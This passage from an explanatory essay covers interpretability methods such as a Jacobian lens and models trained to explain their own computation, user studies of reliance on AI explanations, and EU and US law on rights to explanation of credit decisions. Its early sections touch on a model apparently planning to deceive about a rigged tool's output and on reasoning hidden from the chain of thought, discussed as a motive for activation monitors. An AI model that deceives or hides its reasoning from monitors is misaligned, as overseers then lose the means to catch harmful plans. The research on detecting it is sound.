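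A verbalizer can express relations between concepts, but it may invent them. The lens lists words rather than writing sentences, so it can't invent these relations, but a reader may build a false story from a few suggestive words. In a scenario like the one with the rigged tool, the lens listed "hiding" before the tool had returned the false result. The researchers trace the word to the system prompt, which described the tool's output as private, though a reader could take it as evidence of a plan to deceive. The same might be true of some references to deception in the autoencoder's descriptions.

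The lens takes far less computation than the autoencoder. It needs one multiplication by a table at each layer, while the autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens about every activation, which makes the autoencoder impractical for conversations longer than about ten thousand tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the lens that sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each and gives little weight to clusters that produce poor readings. This version was better than the original at finding the unspoken steps in a model's reasoning.

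### Training a model to explain its own computation

Both methods rely on researchers to extract the words. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, instead trained models to answer questions about their own workings. In one task, they added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and asked the model whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. They knew the correct reply because they had run the model with and without the hint.

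After training, Qwen3-8B was completely right about its own answers 83.4% of the time, up from 8.9%. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same examples to explain Qwen's answers, scored 58.1%. On a harder task, predicting what would happen if someone replaced an internal activation, Qwen scored 64.0% and Llama 54.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations.

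The gap on the hint task is much larger than the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for ordinary self-explanations, but it has more than one possible cause. The model that explains is a retrained copy of the model that answered, so it may predict the effect of a hint by working out what it would choose, without observing the original computation. In another task, models described which inputs activated a feature of Llama-3.1-8B. The older Llama-3-8B did this about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, while a Llama model with 70 billion weights did somewhat worse. The advantage apparently came from having similar activations, which a closely related model can also have. Whether a model is explaining itself or a similar model may not matter to someone who only wants accurate explanations, though Li and colleagues advise checking explanations against experiments when the stakes are high.

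### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

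According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the steps into its chain of thought, so people who read only the text will miss more. Investigations of real incidents also often depend on what a model was representing when it acted. Lindsey concludes that it is becoming more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The Jacobian lens takes little enough compute to run on large numbers of conversations, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does not claim that it would reveal every harmful plan. A behaviour that training had made automatic might bypass the reportable states, as Claude's line breaks did.

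## What explanations do for the people who read them

Researchers who read a model's activations can test what they find by intervening on the model. Most other people see an explanation in a chat window, next to an answer, and want to know whether to believe the answer. An explanation can help them decide even if it isn't faithful, and a faithful one may not help, so researchers study helpfulness separately. They count the mistakes people make when given answers with and without explanations.

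The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. A person's overall score can hide how well they do this. If a system is right 60% of the time, the score of someone who uses it is

score = 0.6 × (share of right answers accepted) + 0.4 × (share of wrong answers corrected)

Suppose a system answers 60% of questions correctly. A person who accepts 70% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones scores 54%. An explanation that persuaded her to accept every answer would raise her score to 60%, but she would no longer catch any errors.

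### Quiz players with a computer partner

Quizbowl is a trivia game in which each question starts with obscure clues and gets easier. Players can interrupt at any word, and they gain ten points for a right answer and lose five for a wrong one. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) gave players a computer partner that could show its best guesses with scores, the text that supported its top guess, and the important words in the question. For a question about a river whose central basin is called "the cuvette", the partner gave the Congo a score of 0.1987 and the Zambezi 0.1121.

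These explanations were faithful because the text on the screen had produced the guess. The program searched Wikipedia and old quiz questions for the closest match and took its answer from that document. Experienced players knew enough to overrule the computer when it was wrong. Novices interrupted more boldly with its help but were worse at telling good guesses from bad ones.

### Fluent explanations and stated probabilities

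Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, compared a fluent explanation with other kinds of help. They gave 100 people ten visual puzzles, each a grid of nine panels with one missing. One group of 20 worked alone. The other four groups saw an AI system's answer, either by itself or with an explanation written by a language model, a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered, or the probability the system gave each option. The system was wrong on four of the ten puzzles.

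People working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Seeing the system's answer raised this to 53.5%, and adding the heat map raised it to 55%. Cohen and colleagues also ran a version with 80 people and ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, in which the AI again gave four wrong answers.

| Task and type of help | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall score |
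|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people shown probabilities corrected 30 wrong answers and people shown a fluent explanation corrected 13, though each group saw only 80 wrong answers in total. Cohen and colleagues report that error correction differed significantly across the kinds of help (p < .001), but they give the same test statistic for the overall score, which suggests a copying mistake. They have since changed the paper's title, which now includes "Different Strategies for Different Tasks" and no longer mentions a paradox.

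In the LSAT study, by contrast, the model's explanation helped people both to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem better than a visual one. The LSAT study's test statistics for error correction and overall score are identical, however, so it is unclear whether the difference in error correction is significant.

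Probabilities helped the LSAT group little because the model gave nearly every answer it chose a very high probability, right or wrong. On the puzzles, the probabilities varied more and matched the system's accuracy better. A stated probability is therefore useful only if it is well calibrated, and a reader can't judge calibration from a single answer.

A larger study casts doubt on the LSAT result. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people worked on ten LSAT-style problems with a chatbot that was right on five. People who saw only its answers solved 6.18 problems on average, and those who also saw a summary of its reasoning solved 6.11. The summary did raise trust in the chatbot, from 3.61 to 3.83 out of 5. People in every group thought they had solved about eight problems.

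A third group saw the full reasoning and solved only 5.46 problems. This result is harder to interpret because that group had to press a button to see the final answer and used a different model, although that model was equally accurate on these problems. The result from Fernandes and colleagues deserves more weight on whether written reasoning helps with such problems, because they had about nine times as many people per group as Cohen and colleagues. However, a summary of a model's reasoning may be less useful than an explanation written for the reader.

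### Traces, summaries and arguments on both sides

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted readers who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek's R1 model, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

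| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| A later explanation in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Later arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

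Palod and colleagues found that a one-sided explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The full reasoning increased acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Two-sided arguments increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, and the summary did the same to a lesser extent. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help them tell the difference.

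"False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was lowest with the two-sided arguments (40.9%) and highest with no explanation (47.3%). Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so people shown the two-sided arguments rejected only about seven more wrong answers than people shown no explanation, a difference that could be chance. A stronger finding is that nothing helped much, since even the best groups were right in only 60.4% of their judgments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

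Readers were also poor judges of which text described the model's reasoning. When asked whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the full reasoning traces. The one-sided explanations came from DeepSeek V3, a model that had not produced the answers.

### Answers with sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources together. Each of their 308 participants answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta also answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

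| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta's answers, whether they were right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. Adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of that reduction. People agreed with many wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided.

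Kim and colleagues recorded no clicks on sources from 189 of the 308 participants. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. Part of this difference may be because careful people are more likely to click. Most answers from people who clicked were still wrong, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the citations in commercial products.

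Sources can also persuade people who don't read them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five. Citations increased trust even when they were random, but people who checked them trusted the answers less. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's references received more attention than any other system's, but users clicked on only about 12% of them and were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

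People sound more careful when they describe their own habits. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and about 95% said they checked answers some of the time. Only 14 said they always did, so the survey is compatible with the low click rates. People may also check in ways that click counts miss, such as running their own search, one of the most common methods in the survey.

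### What a reader can check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, whose work Palod and colleagues cite, argued that explanations help people make better decisions only if they let people verify the answer. Their argument accounts for much of the pattern. A reader can open a source about Brazil's population and compare the number with Theta's. An explanation without sources only adds more statements from the same system, and a reader who doesn't know the facts can judge only how good they sound.

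Readers can sometimes refute an explanation using only the information in it. Theta wrote in one explanation that Brazil had more than two-thirds of South America's people, but gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with Theta 69.7% of the time across three wrong answers with contradictions of this kind, compared with 83.3% when the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent.

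Readers therefore need the knowledge and patience to check an explanation, as well as something in it to check. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about caring for a plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong physics answer included its calculation, which multiplied the force by the mass instead of dividing by it. A reader who remembers Newton's second law could spot this error at once. Yet across the three subjects, people rated wrong answers only slightly less accurate than right ones (3.63 versus 3.78 out of 5). Among those who saw some indication of the chatbot's confidence, the gap was not significantly larger for physics than for the other subjects.

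High-confidence indicators raised the ratings from 3.62 to 3.77, about as much as being right did. The researchers assigned the indicators without regard to whether the answer was right, so the experiment cannot show whether accurate indicators would help. In interviews, people disagreed about what such indicators meant. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer for her.

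Long reasoning is particularly hard to check. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that reasoning traces were repetitive and jumped between ideas, and some used web searches or their own knowledge instead. Layout also affects how well people find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, put errors into some of GPT-5's reasoning and showed it to 50 people in six formats. People preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they more often mistook correct reasoning for wrong, and they often reported high trust but little willingness to verify.

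Some results don't fit the idea that explanations work by letting people verify answers. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they could not solve a problem judged the answer correctly 46.7% of the time with no explanation and 58.9% with the full reasoning. They may have been able to check some steps or notice when the reasoning sounded confused. Those who said they already knew the solution judged correctly 80% of the time with no explanation, and none of the explanations improved on that.

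A lay reader cannot check a claim about a model's inner process. If Claude explains its answer to the spider question by writing that spiders have eight legs, a user can check this against a picture of a spider. If Claude writes that it first identified the animal and then recalled the number of legs, the user would need the model's weights and an experiment like the swap of "spider" for "ant" to check. Without them, the user can judge the explanation only by how plausible it sounds, and DeepSeek V3's explanations of another model's answers sounded more plausible than that model's own reasoning.

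## What the law accepts as an explanation

Someone who can't check a company's account of its system can sometimes get a court or regulator to check it. The main legal rights to an explanation cover decisions about people, such as refusing them credit. They would matter if a bank refused an applicant a loan because of a language model's answer about whether she was likely to repay it, but they don't entitle anyone to know why Claude answered "8".

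In Europe, these rights can apply even when one company produces the assessment and another acts on it. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on the German credit agency SCHUFA. Under that ruling, a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The same would presumably apply to a language model's assessment of an applicant.

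### A refusal over ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in court papers as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. CK sought an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. But the information it sent suggested her credit standing was very good.

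In 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. The city authority enforcing the judgment nonetheless decided that the company had done enough, so CK went to a second court, in Vienna. That court appointed an expert, who thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose at least the data it had used, its formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also thought the company should list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

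The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. One of its questions was about faithfulness, though it didn't use that word. The court asked whether CK had to receive enough information to determine whether the decision "was actually based on the information provided".

### What the Court of Justice decided

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show which of the person's data the system used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand how the system used that data.

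The Court relied mainly on the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people contest automated decisions, and they can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons. The judges also compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions emphasise usefulness, the Romanian relevance, and the Spanish and Polish importance. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation should satisfy all of them.

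A company can't meet this standard by handing over a complex formula or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Philosophers make much the same objection to a complete trace of a network's calculations. The company also can't plead that its system is too complicated to explain.

The Court of Justice suggested telling the person how much a change in her data would have changed the result. To invent an example, Dun & Bradstreet might tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed such explanations in 2017, calling them "counterfactual explanations". The Court left the Vienna court to decide whether such an explanation would be enough for CK.

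The judgment also deals with the contradiction in what Dun & Bradstreet had told her. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the favourable one based on equal weighting, the company has to explain the difference. It cannot satisfy the law by clearly explaining a calculation that did not lead to the refusal.

However, the Court reworded the Vienna court's question to ask what the company must explain, and answered that. It did not say that CK must be able to verify the explanation herself, and it did not adopt the expert's list.

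A data protection authority or a court may be able to check the explanation on her behalf. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a fuller answer would reveal trade secrets, and Austrian law generally let companies refuse on that ground. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company has to show the supposed secret to the authority or court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. An official could check an explanation of a formula like Dun & Bradstreet's by comparing it with the calculation, but for a language model the authority would have to run experiments or require the company to run them.

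### The general system or the particular decision

The judgment bears on a dispute that began in 2017, before the GDPR took effect, when Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the regulation contained no right to an explanation of a particular decision. On their reading, companies had to describe only how their systems worked in general. The words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding by itself. The articles require companies to give information about "the logic involved" both when they collect data and when a person asks for information later. When data is collected, there is no decision to explain yet, and Wachter and colleagues thought the phrase should mean the same thing in both cases.

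Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that year that "meaningful information about the logic involved" amounts to a right to explanation, whatever one calls it. They argued for judging the information by what it lets a person do, which should at least include exercising her rights under the GDPR.

The Court cites neither side, but its reasoning is close to Selbst and Powles's. The Court used recital 71 to interpret the binding article and found "a genuine right to an explanation" covering both how the mechanism works and the result in the person's case. A developer's general description would explain at most how the mechanism works, for the reasons raised in the philosophical debate over such descriptions.

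One of Wachter and colleagues' arguments still has some force. The Court stated that the right to ask for information forms a whole with the duties that apply when a company collects data. It did not explain how the same phrase could require the company, at the time of collection, to account for a result that does not exist yet. Presumably a general description is enough at that stage and a specific one is due later. The ruling also leaves national courts to decide how detailed "procedure and principles" must be, and it covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

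The GDPR may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025 as part of a wider package. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, those amendments were still under negotiation when the package's AI provisions became law in July 2026.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, gives a person a separate right to ask the organisation that made a decision about her for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is broader than the GDPR right in that it also applies when a human official made the final choice based on the system's output.

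The Article 86 right is narrower in other ways. The system's use has to be on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that this list includes assessing people's creditworthiness. The person also has to believe that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Finally, Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, concludes in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 does not apply whenever the GDPR right does. An essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, likewise predicts that the GDPR will limit Article 86's practical effect.

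It is not entirely clear whether anyone can use the right yet. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026.

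But the provision that classifies the listed uses as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that no credit system is legally high-risk until December 2027, which would leave Article 86 with nothing to apply to. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, which already exists. The amending regulation does not mention Article 86, so a court may have to decide.

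The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the rule means a private bank that leaves its existing credit system unchanged might never owe anyone an Article 86 explanation. A product would probably lose this exemption soon if its developer kept replacing the underlying language model.

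### Principal reasons in American credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender to give the applicant the specific principal reasons for a refusal, or to tell her that she can ask for them. It is not enough to say that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards.

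The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered or scored. It suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain why the factor counted against her.

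For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The largest shortfalls are the principal reasons. In this invented example, the applicant has 65 points and the pass mark is 100:

| Factor | Applicant | People who just passed | All applicants |
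|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 45 |
| Time at address | 5 | 25 | 22 |
| Past payments | 40 | 42 | 45 |

Time at address is the applicant's largest shortfall compared with people who barely passed (20 points), while income is her largest compared with all applicants (25 points). The two methods give different results because they compare her with different groups, and both results are correct. The law accepts either one, and a lender that gave two reasons would name both factors anyway.

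In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, rejected an algorithm's complexity as an excuse, as the Court of Justice did three years later. A lender can't lawfully use a model to make decisions if it can't give accurate and specific reasons for them. The circular also warned that lenders must be able to validate the approximations that post-hoc explanation methods produce, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. A second circular, in 2023, added that lenders can't tick the nearest reason on a standard form if it doesn't reflect the actual reason for the decision.

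Circulars are only guidance, which the Bureau can withdraw, as it did with 67 documents in May 2025. Withdrawing these circulars would not end the duty to give accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B.

### Explaining a language model's verdict on an applicant

Suppose a bank gives a language model a loan application and follows its advice to refuse. The two established standards, the GDPR after the Court's ruling and Regulation B, treat the possible explanations in similar ways:

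| Explanation | GDPR | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer built and trained the model | No, it does not show which of her data mattered | No, it gives no specific reason |
| Every calculation the network made | No, it is neither concise nor intelligible | No, it does not identify the principal reasons |
| The model's own stated reasons | Only if they match what decided the case | Only if they match what decided the case |
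| The details that contributed most | Probably, if the bank also explains how they counted | Yes, if the bank can validate the scores |
| A change that would have reversed the result | Possibly, as the Court suggested | Only if it reveals the principal reasons |

The reasons a model writes for its own decision are the easiest to get and look the most like what the law requires. "Your income is too low for a loan of this size" is short, specific and clear. But if the model would have approved the same application from a different postcode, that explanation may leave out a principal reason. Self-written reasons are not reliable enough to take on trust, so the bank would have to test them before sending them to anyone.

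The bank could do so without access to the weights, by changing one detail at a time and rerunning the model. Because the model's answers can vary, the bank would need to run each version several times. Suppose the model refused the original application in 46 of 50 runs, but in only 9 of 50 when the bank raised the stated income from €24,000 to €30,000. The bank could then truthfully say that income mattered a great deal. The applicant might fairly object that the model approved her original application in 4 of the 50 runs, so she was also a little unlucky. Neither standard clearly allows for luck as a reason for a refusal.

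Knowing which details to change is harder. The methods in Regulation B's commentary assume that a lender has a list of factors with points for each. A language model that reads a whole application may respond to a name, a spelling mistake or the tone of a covering letter. If the bank never varies these, it could unknowingly leave out a principal reason. Tracing the computation inside the network might point to something the bank had not considered, but the bank would still have to confirm it with further runs and put it in plain words.

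Both standards require a kind of faithfulness. The Court's phrase is "actually applied", and Regulation B's commentary refers to factors the lender actually considered or scored. A bank can meet both standards without describing the network's internal steps, but it would violate both if it gave a sensible reason that played no part in the refusal.

Article 86 has no comparable wording. BEUC argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful" should also apply to Article 86, and a court would probably be reluctant to call a false explanation meaningful. But the organisation makes the decision, and the system may only advise. An official could therefore describe "the main elements of the decision" by giving her own reasons for following the advice. Those reasons could be sincere and still not explain why the model gave that advice. BEUC has asked for official guidelines on what Article 86 requires,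 and warns that without them the right could become a formality.
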